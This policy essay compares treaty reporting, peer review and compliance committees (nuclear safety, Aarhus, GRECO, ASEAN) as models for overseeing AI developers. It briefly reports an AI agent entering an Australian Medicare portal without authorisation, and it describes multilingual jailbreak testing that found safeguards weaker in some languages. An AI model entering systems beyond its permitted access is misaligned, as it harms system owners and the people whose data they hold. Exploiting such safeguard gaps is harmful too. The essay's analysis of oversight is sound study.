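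States that want to improve are also more likely to report, so reporting may not cause the improvement that accompanies it. For example, a government that has decided to reduce torture may retrain its police and also send its reports on time. Wealthier states, and those that have ratified many human rights treaties, are also more likely to report. Creamer and Simmons reply that reporting states start out no better at respecting rights than other states, and that dictatorships don't systematically avoid reporting. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but a state with a bad record may still have a government that wants to improve it. They also find that states which let individuals complain to the torture committee are much more likely to report, and that this predicts reporting far better than the amount of torture does. But accepting complaints is also a sign of willingness,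 so this finding is as much evidence for the objection as against it.

A better test would compare states that began reporting for reasons unrelated to their intentions, such as a donor paying for the staff. There is also evidence against the learning explanation from an interview study in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, cited by Creamer and Simmons, which found that officials were generally unwilling to learn much from the process.

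The committees are weak. Their members are unpaid and sometimes take more than a year to respond to a report. By 2000, nearly half of those elected had been government employees. Reporting can also become a ritual in which officials complete the forms and forget the purpose. But prisoners' lawyers and women's groups can give the committees first-hand accounts of abuses, and an AI committee would have no such source for models that a company uses only internally.

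### Nuclear safety reviews

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is closer to AI in subject because it covers a dangerous technology that few expert organisations operate. Governments negotiated it after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and it has been in force since 24 October 1996, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notice *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015). The IAEA calls the convention an incentive instrument. It sets general duties, such as having an independent regulator, and requires each party to report on how it carries them out.

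The parties meet about every three years. Each submits a national report several months beforehand, and the others send written questions about it. At the meeting, the parties divide into groups, where each presents its report, answers further questions and hears what its peers think it does well or should improve. Much of this discussion is confidential, which may make officials more frank but gives the public less information. The convention has no sanctions, and parties that disagree about what it means must consult one another at a meeting.

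The reviewers rely mainly on what the regulator tells them. They don't visit the plants, though a government can separately invite an IAEA team to examine a plant or its regulator. Japan took part in the reviews for years before the tsunami of March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and caused three reactors to melt down. The reviewers had plenty of expertise, but reviewing national reports was unlikely to reveal that one site's defences were too low.

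### The amendment that became a declaration

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a stricter rule. Its amendment would have required operators to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The same objectives would have applied to existing plants "in order to identify and implement appropriate safety improvements", which could have been expensive for countries with many old reactors.

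At the review meeting in spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a special conference on the proposal. American and Russian envoys tried to stop it, according to diplomats quoted in a Bloomberg report on Swissinfo. The United States generated more nuclear power than any other country, and Russia exported more reactors. Nasralla (2015) reports in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* that opponents argued the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments.

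Under the convention, an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the conference, warned in his opening statement that a two-tier system would be "a clear loss". An amendment takes effect once three-quarters of all parties have ratified it, which meant 58 of the 77. The conference could have adopted the text by a two-thirds majority of all parties if it failed to reach consensus, but the parties chose to proceed by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto.

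IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that on 9 February 2015 the parties concluded that they could not agree on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The Declaration is not legally binding, and its principles guide the parties "as appropriate". Under its principles, new plants should meet objectives similar to those in the Swiss text. Governments should have existing plants' safety assessed regularly and see that operators make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in a timely manner.

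The Declaration did change the parties' national reports. Starting with the next review meeting, each report was to reflect the Declaration's principles and include an overview of the measures and plans for improving existing plants. That meeting would also examine the technical standards each country used to apply the principles.

Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the result a success for nuclear safety worldwide in his agency's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that without the support of the major nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". Both judgments are defensible. Switzerland failed to create a new legal duty, but every party now had to explain what it was doing about its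 old reactors.

The parties examined the Declaration's principles at their review meeting in 2017, and national reports have continued to address them. The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, and the parties did not hold a combined eighth and ninth review until March 2023. They had gone six years without questioning one another in person, and nobody had the power under the convention to require an earlier meeting.

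It is hard to say how many safety improvements the Declaration caused. Grossi told the conference that nearly all parties with nuclear plants had already reassessed their safety after Fukushima or committed to doing so. The European Union had made a similar objective legally binding on its members in July 2014. The Declaration therefore required little of many governments beyond their existing plans, as Downs and his colleagues would expect of a text that everyone accepts. It probably mattered more where a regulator wanted improvements and could tell its government that foreign experts would soon ask about them.

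### What AI companies tell the OECD

The nearest equivalent for AI developers is a reporting framework that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened in February 2025. It is based on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which came out of the Hiroshima Process that the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023.

Its questionnaire has seven parts: identifying and evaluating risks; managing risks and protecting systems; publishing information about models; governing the organisation and handling incidents; marking AI-generated content; researching safety; and working on wider human interests. A developer might describe how it uses outside testers or how it decides that a risk is too high for release.

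The OECD published the first 20 reports in April 2025. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, but also small firms and a South Korean school. Meta and the Chinese developers did not take part. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how much of frontier AI the framework covers.

The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify them. Other participants don't question a company the way governments question one another about nuclear plants. Readers can check whether an answer is complete and whether it contradicts the company's other publications, and they can use the yearly updates to see which practices have changed. But if a company says it tests for dangerous biological abilities, the form doesn't show whether the tests were any good.

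Such reports might improve in the way that disclosures did under an American law on "conflict minerals". The law, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, required companies to disclose each year whether they had obtained certain minerals from mines that armed groups controlled in the Congo. Creamer and Simmons note that the first reports were uninformative, because companies typically claimed that they couldn't tell who controlled the mines. But some companies then began to trace their supplies, and independent auditors learned to certify sources. This is only partly encouraging for the OECD framework, because the American companies had a legal duty to report, whereas AI developers can stop reporting.

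### Joint tests by the AI institutes

Governments can test a company's models themselves instead of relying on its word. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a China-based organisation with international contributors, credits the United States with promoting the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

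The network has run joint tests mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries can measure the same thing. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, its use of several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text.

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to get two openly available models to help with crimes, reveal private information or break their rules in other ways. Human reviewers and another AI model judged the answers, and their judgments didn't always match. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and better against some types of harm. A company that tests only in English could therefore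 honestly report that its safeguards work when they don't work for many of its users.

The third exercise covered agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software and websites. Singapore led one group of tests, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cyber attacks. The published account lists nine participating members, and the United States isn't among them. The account again deals mainly with the testing method, because agent testing is still immature.

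These exercises are a precursor to strict monitoring. Nobody used them to decide whether a company had kept a promise, and the institutes can't block a release because of a joint result. The institutes also depend on developers for access to models that aren't public. But a common testing method would make it much easier to monitor any duty imposed later. If the same test gives different results for the same model in Tokyo and London, a developer accused of breaking its promise can cite the more favourable one.

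### Shared sources of fact

Governments also need to agree on what the dangers are. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned at the Bletchley summit, summarises published research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI but doesn't recommend policies. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Its advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries. Because a yearly edition goes out of date quickly, its writers issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

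The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 in the same resolution that set up the Global Dialogue. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. They synthesise existing research and must not prescribe policies. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

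The two bodies overlap considerably. The Bletchley report started earlier and concentrates on general-purpose AI, while the UN panel has a mandate from nearly all the world's governments and a fixed place on the Dialogue's agenda. Neither can demand a company's internal test results or visit a laboratory, so both will tend to learn of a new danger after the developers do. They can, however, make it harder for a government to reject a proposed duty by claiming that the risk is imaginary. Scientists' estimates of acid damage had the same effect in the air pollution talks, but those scientists had measurements from a network that governments had agreed to fund.

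### The Medicare portal

Yearly reports come too late to help in an emergency, so many safety regimes also require prompt notice of accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September, so the notice came 72 to 101 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after its discovery.

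Better logs and closer supervision of agents would shorten the detection lag, and the stability of any agreement depends partly on that lag. A reporting deadline affects only the time between detection and reporting.

No international AI commitment set such a deadline. The Hiroshima code, under which OpenAI had reported, asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents responsibly, including with governments. It doesn't set a time limit, specify which incidents count, or require a company to notify the country affected.

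National laws helped only slightly more. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal data is likely to cause serious harm, and allows up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach. But this duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, not on the developer whose AI agent got in. A government agency that doesn't know about an intrusion can't start the assessment.

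California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovery. The state's definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so unauthorised access to a portal would probably not qualify on its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but the report goes to the EU's AI Office, and it is doubtful whether an event in Australia would count. On the known facts, probably no rule with a deadline obliged OpenAI to tell Australia sooner.

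Nuclear safety had a similar gap until 1986. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident two days after it happened, and only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months governments had adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders and affect them. An AI version would have to put the duty on the developer or its home government, since the victim may be the last to know. It would also have to state when the time limit for reporting begins. If it begins at discovery, a company that monitors less carefully gets more time to report, so the convention would also need to require companies to keep and review logs of what agents do.

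Public incident counts can't fill the gap. The World Internet Conference reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, using data from an OECD monitor. The monitor relies on news coverage, so it misses incidents that no journalist has heard of, and some of the increase reflects greater interest in AI.

### Adding a question instead of a duty

The Vienna Declaration shows how a reporting form can widen a commitment when the parties won't change the treaty. Human rights committees have gone further by choosing many of the questions themselves. Under a simplified procedure, a committee sends a government a list of issues, and the government's answers count as its report. The committee can therefore ask about a problem that nobody had in mind when governments negotiated the treaty. In 2014, the UN General Assembly encouraged all the committees to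 use this procedure.

The same could happen with AI. The Hiroshima questionnaire could include a question on whether developers test a model before employees start using it, which would extend the commitment to an earlier stage. A question about agents that enter other people's systems would extend it to another risk. After the Medicare case, an obvious addition would be how many days passed between discovering each serious incident and notifying the government concerned. Once several companies had reported taking three days, a company that took a month would be under pressure to explain the delay, and governments would have a realistic figure to put into law.

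A new question obliges a party at most to answer it, but governments notice when questions start to work like duties. China and Russia are among the states that have submitted complaints about the human rights committees, and Creamer and Simmons quote the charge that these bodies have taken on responsibilities "not envisaged" in the treaties. Those states still have a legal duty to report, whereas the Hiroshima framework is voluntary. A company that dislikes a question can leave it blank or withdraw, so the OECD has to weigh each searching question against the participants it might lose. To reduce that risk, it could make a new question optional for the first year and publish which companies answered it.

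## Compliance committees and peer pressure in regional agreements

When a company leaves a question on the OECD's form blank, nobody is responsible for deciding whether it has broken its promise. A compliance committee can make that kind of decision without being a court. One of the busiest such committees works under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty covering most of Europe and parts of Central Asia. The Convention gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions that affect the environment, and challenge those decisions in court.

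Article 15 of the Aarhus Convention provides for "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative" arrangements to review compliance, as the Government of Ireland's *Consultation on Ireland's Draft Plan of Action* explains. The parties set up a compliance committee at their first meeting in 2002. Its nine members are legal experts who serve in a personal capacity and without pay.

### A complaint against the European Union

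In December 2008 the environmental law group ClientEarth complained that the EU was breaking the Convention. The EU's courts would hear a challenge to an EU decision only from someone the decision affected individually, and environmental groups almost never passed that test.

Any member of the public can file a complaint with the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee, whereas the Montreal Protocol's committee takes cases only from governments and the secretariat. The complaints can be about local matters. Landmark Chambers' *Fresh Aarhus Challenges* describes one from 2026, in which an individual complained that a Scottish island council had received 860 objections to an electricity substation but heard from only two objectors. Governments can also file complaints against each other, but they rarely do. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych,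 2026) has 96 summary entries for complaints from the public and two for complaints from governments.

The committee first decides whether a complaint is admissible. It rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable. It also considers whether the complainant could have used a national court or appeal body without unreasonable delay. To save time, members can make this preliminary decision by email if all of them expressly agree, according to a report from the committee's early years by UNECE (2005), the UN commission that provides its secretariat. ClientEarth could not reasonably have been expected to try the EU's courts first, because its complaint was that it had no access to them.

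The committee then gathers the facts. The government has up to five months to reply, and both sides submit documents and can speak at a public hearing. In ClientEarth's case, the main evidence was published judgments. The committee issued the first part of its findings in 2011, then waited for the EU's highest court to decide related cases. In January 2015, that court left its strict test in place.

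The committee sends its draft findings to both sides for comment. It concluded in its June 2016 draft that the courts' test was too strict and that the EU's procedure for reviewing its own decisions didn't make up for this, as ClientEarth's *Aarhus Compliance Committee finds the EU in violation* reported. The final version followed in March 2017.

If the government agrees, the committee can make recommendations to it straight away. Otherwise it submits them to the Meeting of the Parties, held every four years. At the 2017 meeting the EU wouldn't endorse the findings, and the parties postponed the decision to 2021. Shortly before the 2021 meeting, the EU changed its law to let environmental groups ask for an internal review of many more EU decisions. The parties then endorsed the findings, almost 13 years after the complaint.

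After endorsing a finding, the parties usually ask the government for a plan with dates. According to EPL, a Ukrainian environmental law group, the plan in a Ukrainian case on production-sharing agreements was due by July 2022, progress reports were due by October 2023 and October 2024, and the parties were to review the matter in 2025. If a government still doesn't comply, the parties can declare it in non-compliance, issue a caution, or suspend its special rights and privileges under the treaty.

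### New duties through interpretation

Lawyers disagree about the legal force of an endorsed finding. Schneider and Andrusevych call its binding character undisputed, which is too strong. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg hold that findings don't bind directly but, once endorsed, count as the parties' shared view of what the treaty means. Jonas Ebbesson, who chaired the committee for ten years, similarly writes in *Ten years a chair* (2025) that endorsed findings have significant legal effect for interpreting the Convention.

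The committee can therefore widen the Convention without an amendment. Slovakia issued the building permit for two reactors at the Mochovce nuclear plant in 1986, long before it joined the Convention. The committee found that the Convention still applied when the authorities later reconsidered or updated the permit's conditions. In another case it found that the EU's duties cover the European Commission's decisions on state aid (government subsidies to companies). An AI committee could use the Mochovce reasoning to apply a testing duty to new versions of a model that was on the market before the duty existed.

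A government may think it complies with an agreement when it joins and learn later that it doesn't. Ireland used more than 60 pieces of legislation to implement the Aarhus Convention before ratifying it in 2012. The Convention's compliance committee has since accepted ten complaints against Ireland, all from the public, and the parties have endorsed findings of non-compliance in three of them.

### Postponed findings

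Governments can also resist this kind of widening. At the 2021 meeting, the EU asked for a second postponement, this time of the state aid finding. *EU and Belarus politics overshadow Aarhus meeting of the Parties* (Bechtel, 2021) reports that the European Parliament had agreed to change the law but the member states had not. Norway and Switzerland objected strongly, but the parties postponed the decision and endorsed the finding only in 2025.

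A British case then caused a larger dispute. In 2017 Friends of the Earth complained that ministers hadn't consulted the public on the bill for leaving the EU before introducing it in parliament. The committee upheld the complaint in October 2025 and also found that Britain had no consistent arrangements for consulting the public on draft laws that may significantly affect the environment, according to Friends of the Earth's *Briefing* (2025). The British environment ministry accused the committee of an "expansionist approach", according to the barristers' chambers No5 (2026). The objection has some basis. In ClientEarth's case the committee had said that the Convention's rules on access to review don't cover bodies acting in a legislative capacity, and a ministry drafting a bill is close to acting in that capacity.

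Accounts of the November 2025 meeting differ. According to the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025), the EU proposed postponing consideration of findings adopted shortly before the meeting to an extraordinary session in 2026, because governments hadn't had time to study them. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg write that Britain, with EU support, tried to put off all discussion of the findings until 2029, although the committee had followed the same timetable as for the previous six meetings. "We have played by your rules," the committee's chair, Áine Ryall, told the governments. In the end they postponed only the decision on Britain.

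When the committee asked Britain for a plan of action in April 2026, the government replied that providing one would be inappropriate because the parties hadn't endorsed the finding, according to Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*. Britain had itself refused to endorse it. A government can thus delay the follow-up by delaying endorsement.

If consensus fails, the Convention's rules allow a decision by a three-quarters majority vote. But the Council of the EU counts 27 EU votes out of 48, so the other parties can outvote a small country but not the EU. Bechtel, a lawyer at ClientEarth, defends the custom of deciding by consensus because it also prevents the EU from imposing its will on everyone else.

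The parties also chose new committee members at the 2025 meeting, and the European Commission nominated an official from its legal service. Norway, Switzerland and the committee's chair objected because the committee had always avoided having members who were serving in the executive. The Commission then accepted a compromise candidate.

### Ten complaints a year, two members of staff

A complaint received in 2026 is numbered 230, which implies about ten complaints a year since 2004. By March 2025 the committee had adopted just over 90 findings on complaints from the public, or four to five a year. It has declared 35 per cent of complaints inadmissible or closed them without findings, but that would still leave six or seven a year, more than it has been able to finish.

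Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, reports that the Aarhus compliance committee had two full-time staff and was still resolving complaints from 2015 to 2017. Ebbesson's main concern is also that the committee has failed to provide timely reviews.

Lack of money has become the most urgent problem. Contributions are voluntary, and in 2025 the parties followed an EU proposal to keep them voluntary, although only about $20,000 was available for 2026. By mid-2026 the secretariat was having to end the contracts of essential staff, according to EEB (2026), a federation of environmental groups. Martins (2026), in *Aarhus Convention*, accuses governments of withholding money because they dislike the findings. That motive is hard to prove because the UN is short of cash generally, but governments that want to weaken the committee can do so by not paying.

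At a working meeting in June 2026, the EU praised the committee's independence but supported a British suggestion that the parties might revisit the 2002 decision that created it (Council of the EU, *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties*, 2026). The committee's chair had proposed that the committee do less of the follow-up on endorsed findings. This would save time but weaken the only independent check on whether a government has done what it promised.

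### How often governments comply

Bechtel credits the findings with wider rights to challenge decisions of the EU and of German authorities, better public participation in Czech environmental assessments, and limits on what British claimants must pay if they lose. Bechtel is a supporter and chose these successes as examples. Samvel (2020), in *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?*, assessed the cases on access to justice from 2004 to 2012 and found some degree of compliance in fewer than 41 per cent of them and no recorded progress in the rest.

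That figure probably understates the final results, because Samvel published the study before the EU changed its law in 2021, and court reforms may take many years. But the study counts partial progress as well as full compliance and covers only one of the Convention's three rights, so the committee's overall success rate remains uncertain. Samvel also found that governments' decisions depended mostly on how a recommendation fitted domestic circumstances, and much less on how closely the committee resembled a court or whether its findings were binding.

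### Belarus loses its privileges

The committee had been examining the persecution of environmental campaigners in Belarus since 2014. In 2021 Belarus's justice ministry demanded documents from Ecohome, a group that had brought complaints to the committee. Ecohome sent more than 1,000 pages, but the ministry called them insufficient, and on 31 August the Supreme Court dissolved the group. The Convention forbids governments from penalising people for using their rights under it.

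That October, after three days of negotiations, the parties voted 37 to 4 to suspend Belarus's privileges from 1 February 2022 unless it reinstated Ecohome. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan sided with Belarus, and Moldova abstained, according to Stop Persecution's *Belarus should stop persecuting environmental activists, UNECE countries insist*. It was the Convention's first vote by the parties on a matter of substance.

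The penalty was light. DeSmog's *Belarus Chastised for Persecuting Environmental Defenders* (2021) explains that a suspended party can't, for example, chair a task force, but it keeps its vote. Belarus did not reinstate the group. In July 2022 President Lukashenko signed a decree to leave the Convention. Soyuz.by's *Belarus to withdraw from Aarhus Convention* says the official reason was a "biased and discriminatory attitude". BlueLink's *Minsk quits Aarhus* reports that the withdrawal took effect on 24 October 2022. Belarusians can no longer complain to the committee about anything their government has done since then.

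The case did benefit others, because it led the parties to create the post of special rapporteur at the same meeting. The rapporteur is an independent expert who can respond to threats against campaigners without waiting years for a finding. The parties created the post by a simple decision that no parliament had to ratify. By mid-2026 the rapporteur, Michel Forst, was handling more than 100 complaints.

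### Escazú's committee has no penalties

Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean adopted a treaty with similar rights at Escazú, Costa Rica, in 2018, and it entered into force in 2021. It goes further than Aarhus in specifically requiring governments to protect environmental defenders and investigate attacks on them. Latin America has more recorded killings of these defenders than any other region.

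Its committee, whose first seven members took office in 2023, also accepts complaints from the public. The treaty describes the committee as "non-adversarial, non-judicial and non-punitive" and requires it to give particular attention to each country's capacities and circumstances. It can make recommendations but has no sanction comparable to suspending a country's privileges. Since suspension had little effect on Belarus, this may matter less than it seems. A state without enough prosecutors to investigate killings needs help more than a caution, as Chayes and Chayes would argue. But local officials protect some attackers, and help alone won't change that. It is too early to tell how the committee will deal with such a case.

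### A new theme in every GRECO round

Since 1999 the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, GRECO, has examined all its members, including the United States, without waiting for complaints. It does this in successive rounds, asking every member the same questions. Experts from other member states send a questionnaire, visit the country and draft a report with recommendations. All the members then discuss and adopt the report. The country has about 18 months to report on what it has done, and GRECO grades its response to each recommendation.

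GRECO's members choose new themes for each round.

| Round | Began | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2000 | Bodies that fight corruption; officials' immunity |
| Second | 2003 | Proceeds of corruption; public administration; companies |
| Third | 2007 | Criminal offences; party funding |
| Fourth | 2012 | Members of parliament, judges and prosecutors |
| Fifth | 2017 | Ministers and other top officials; police |
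| Sixth | 2025 | Regional and local government |

GRECO moved from examining bribery laws to examining the conduct of ministers without any government having to ratify anything. It could do this because the Council of Europe's 20 principles against corruption, adopted in 1997, are broad enough to cover almost any theme. A government that joined in 1999 therefore agreed to let others examine it on subjects that had not yet been chosen. It didn't promise to carry out the recommendations, so GRECO's expansion adds more to what governments must explain than to what they must do.

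If a country does too little, GRECO asks for more frequent reports, writes to its ministers and may send a high-level delegation. Its last resort is to publicly declare the country non-compliant. It first did this in 2019, to Belarus, which had also refused to let GRECO publish its reports on the country. Other governments almost always agree to publication. They have generally complied less with the recommendations on members of parliament than with those on judges and prosecutors, presumably because members of parliament would have to vote for limits on themselves.

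### Two African warnings

African leaders set up the African Peer Review Mechanism in 2003. Governments volunteer to join and then to be reviewed on their politics, economy, companies and social development. Each government first assesses itself, with the help of a national commission that includes civil society. A team led by a member of an independent panel of prominent Africans then visits the country and writes a report. The heads of state of the other members discuss the report with the country's president. The government also adopts a programme of action to deal with the problems.

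The reviewers have sometimes identified tensions before they turned violent. In their 2006 report on Kenya, they drew attention to ethnic divisions and land disputes, and more than 1,000 people died in violence after the December 2007 election. In their report on South Africa, they warned of growing hostility towards foreigners. Thabo Mbeki's government rejected the warning, and in May 2008 mobs killed more than 60 people in attacks on migrants.

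Identifying a country's problems accurately evidently isn't enough to get them fixed. The founding documents mention "appropriate measures" against a government that won't address its problems, but don't specify them, and heads of state are reluctant to press one another. Most of the African Union's members have joined, but many have never completed a review, and governments with the most to hide can stay out or delay.

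### Haze over Southeast Asia

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) takes decisions by consultation and consensus, and its members avoid interfering in one another's affairs. In 1997 and 1998, smoke from land-clearing fires in Indonesia covered Singapore and parts of Malaysia. In 2002 the ASEAN governments signed an agreement on haze that obliges each party to prevent and monitor fires and to respond promptly when an affected neighbour asks for information. The agreement has no compliance committee, and parties must settle disputes "amicably by consultation or negotiation". Outside firefighters can enter a country only with its consent.

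The agreement entered into force in November 2003, after six ratifications, but without Indonesia, the country where most of the fires burned. Indonesia's parliament rejected it in 2008 and approved it only in September 2014, making Indonesia the last of the ten members to do so. In 2015 about 2.6 million hectares burned in Indonesia, and the World Bank estimated the cost to the country at $16 billion. Severe fires returned in 2019 and, on a smaller scale, in 2023.

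Dry weather made all three years worse. After the 2015 fires, President Joko Widodo set up an agency to restore peatland, and in 2019 he made permanent a 2011 freeze on new permits to clear primary forest. These measures may partly explain why smaller areas have burned since 2015. But the freeze began before Indonesia ratified the agreement, and the peatland work followed a national disaster, so there is little sign that the agreement prompted either.

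A regional centre in Singapore publishes satellite data on fires every day, so neighbouring countries know about them within hours. But they often couldn't establish which company was responsible, because governments refused to share full maps of plantation boundaries. Singapore tried to get around this with a 2014 law that lets it fine companies anywhere for smoke that reaches its territory. It served notices on several Indonesian firms, but Indonesia objected, and evidence from plantations abroad was hard to get.

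ASEAN can act more firmly when enough members want to. In October 2021 it excluded the head of Myanmar's junta from its summit because he had not carried out a peace plan he had agreed to, but the war in Myanmar continued.

| Body | What starts a review | Reviewers | Publicity | Strongest measure | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus committee | Complaint from the public or a government; referral | Independent experts | Findings are public | Suspension of privileges | Important reforms, many delays, one withdrawal |
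| Escazú committee | Complaint from the public or a government | Independent experts | Findings are public | Recommendations | Too new to judge |
| GRECO | Every member, in each round | Experts from other members | Public if the government agrees | Public statement of non-compliance | Many reforms, fewer by parliaments |
| African Peer Review Mechanism | Government volunteers | Independent panel, then heads of state | Report published after leaders discuss it | Unspecified "appropriate measures" | Good warnings, weak follow-up |
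| ASEAN haze agreement | A neighbour raises the matter | None | Satellite data are public | Consultation | Severe fires in 2015 and 2019 |

### Wealth, democracy and nearby courts

In the table, the bodies with independent reviewers and public complaints tend to have better records, but they also mostly deal with richer countries that have free newspapers and independent courts. Those countries might have done as well under a weaker procedure.

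Courts certainly explain part of the Aarhus record. Bechtel credits the committee with the limits on legal costs in Britain, but the European Commission also sued Britain over those costs, and the EU's highest court ruled against Britain in 2014. The court also ruled against Germany's restrictions on environmental groups. A government that faced both a committee and a court that could impose fines probably worried more about the court.

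ClientEarth's case against the EU is better evidence of the committee's influence, because the court had upheld the restrictive rules in 2015, so no judgment obliged the EU to change them. The EU changed them anyway, four years after the committee's final findings. It had told the other parties that it respected the Convention, and its parliament and many environmental groups used the findings to press for reform. The committee's influence still depended on politicians and campaigners who were free to use its work.

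Belarus belonged to both GRECO and the Aarhus Convention. GRECO relies on regular reviews by other governments and Aarhus mainly on complaints, but Belarus defied both. Neither procedure had much leverage over a dictatorship that had already accepted isolation from its neighbours. Democracy and wealth don't guarantee compliance either. In 2026 Britain refused a recommendation that would have changed how ministers prepare laws, which is a far greater demand than most.

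The number of complaints is a poor measure of how badly a government behaves. Britain appears in 15 of the 96 entries for public complaints in Schneider and Andrusevych's collection, and Turkmenistan in one. Britain has more environmental groups and lawyers, and its people don't risk prison by complaining.

The procedure has a clearer effect on whether people who complain get an official answer. A group that complains about Britain gets a reasoned finding, even if it takes eight years, while a Singaporean with asthma can complain under the haze agreement only to her own government. Researchers would have to follow similar countries through a change in the rules to separate the effects of procedure and country more firmly. They could, for example, compare Latin American states that joined Escazú with neighbours that didn't. Even that comparison would be skewed, because the governments most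 willing to improve are the most likely to join.

### The ASEAN and African Union texts on AI

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that design or use AI in the region. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, security and accountability, and suggests how a company can assess the risk of a system and decide how closely people should supervise it.

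An expanded edition on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, followed in January 2025. It added subjects such as incident reporting, third-party testing, and ways to show where content comes from. The guide widened to new risks in less than a year, far faster than any treaty could have, because the additions bind nobody. A working group of officials maintains the guide, but no one checks whether companies follow it or whether governments encourage them to.

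ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement is meant to be binding, and ministers announced in October 2025 that they had substantially concluded the negotiations. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, expected it to be the first trade pact to require shared facilities for testing AI and common safeguards for "high-impact" models across ASEAN's ten then-members. That may be optimistic, because ASEAN's own outline of the agreement listed AI among "emerging topics" for cooperation, which suggests that members would be required to discuss AI more than to test it.

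Making the agreement binding wouldn't guarantee that any government would enforce it. ASEAN has had a formal procedure for economic disputes for decades, with panels and the possibility of trade retaliation, but no member has ever brought a case. Governments that won't bring a trade case against a neighbour are unlikely to bring one over AI safety.

In July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy that runs to 2030. Most of it concerns development: data, computing power, skills, investment, and uses in farming, health and education. It also asks governments to adopt national AI strategies and laws and to address risks such as bias, disinformation and job losses. African Union officials coordinate the work, but the strategy creates no body to examine what individual governments have done.

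| Text | Legal force | Follow-up | Feature worth adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN AI guide and generative AI edition | Voluntary | Working group of officials | GRECO-style rounds with a new theme each time |
| ASEAN digital economy agreement | Binding once in force | Meetings of officials; disputes between governments | A contact point for complaints from companies and the public |
| African Union AI strategy | Not binding | Coordination by African Union officials | An AI chapter in African peer reviews |

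GRECO-style rounds would probably suit ASEAN best. Its governments would need consensus only once, on a short list of themes and a yearly timetable, rather than each time a neighbour was to be singled out. The first round could ask each government how it learns of serious AI incidents, and a later one how it tests the AI systems it buys. Every government would answer the same questions, so none would lose face by being chosen. Officials from two other countries could visit each country and write its report. If members could not all accept publication, one government could start by publishing its own report, as Singapore very likely would.

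A complaints procedure would be a much bigger step for ASEAN, but the digital economy agreement is a possible starting point. A company that has to test the same product differently in five countries has a reason to complain, and trade officials are used to hearing from business. Consumer groups could use the same contact point. An independent expert could then publish a short opinion without finding any government at fault.

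The African Peer Review Mechanism already has reviewers and can examine a single subject in a targeted review, so a government could volunteer for one on AI without the other members changing any treaty. Judging by the reviews of Kenya and South Africa, the greater need is for follow-up. The reviewers could return after two years and report publicly on three or four named recommendations, perhaps as a condition of money from the donors who support the strategy.

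### Complaints about secret models

Most people who complain to the Aarhus committee already hold the evidence, such as the letter in which an authority refused them a document or the judgment that dismissed their case. Someone who suspects that one of the few companies building frontier models skipped a safety test has nothing comparable, because the records belong to the company.

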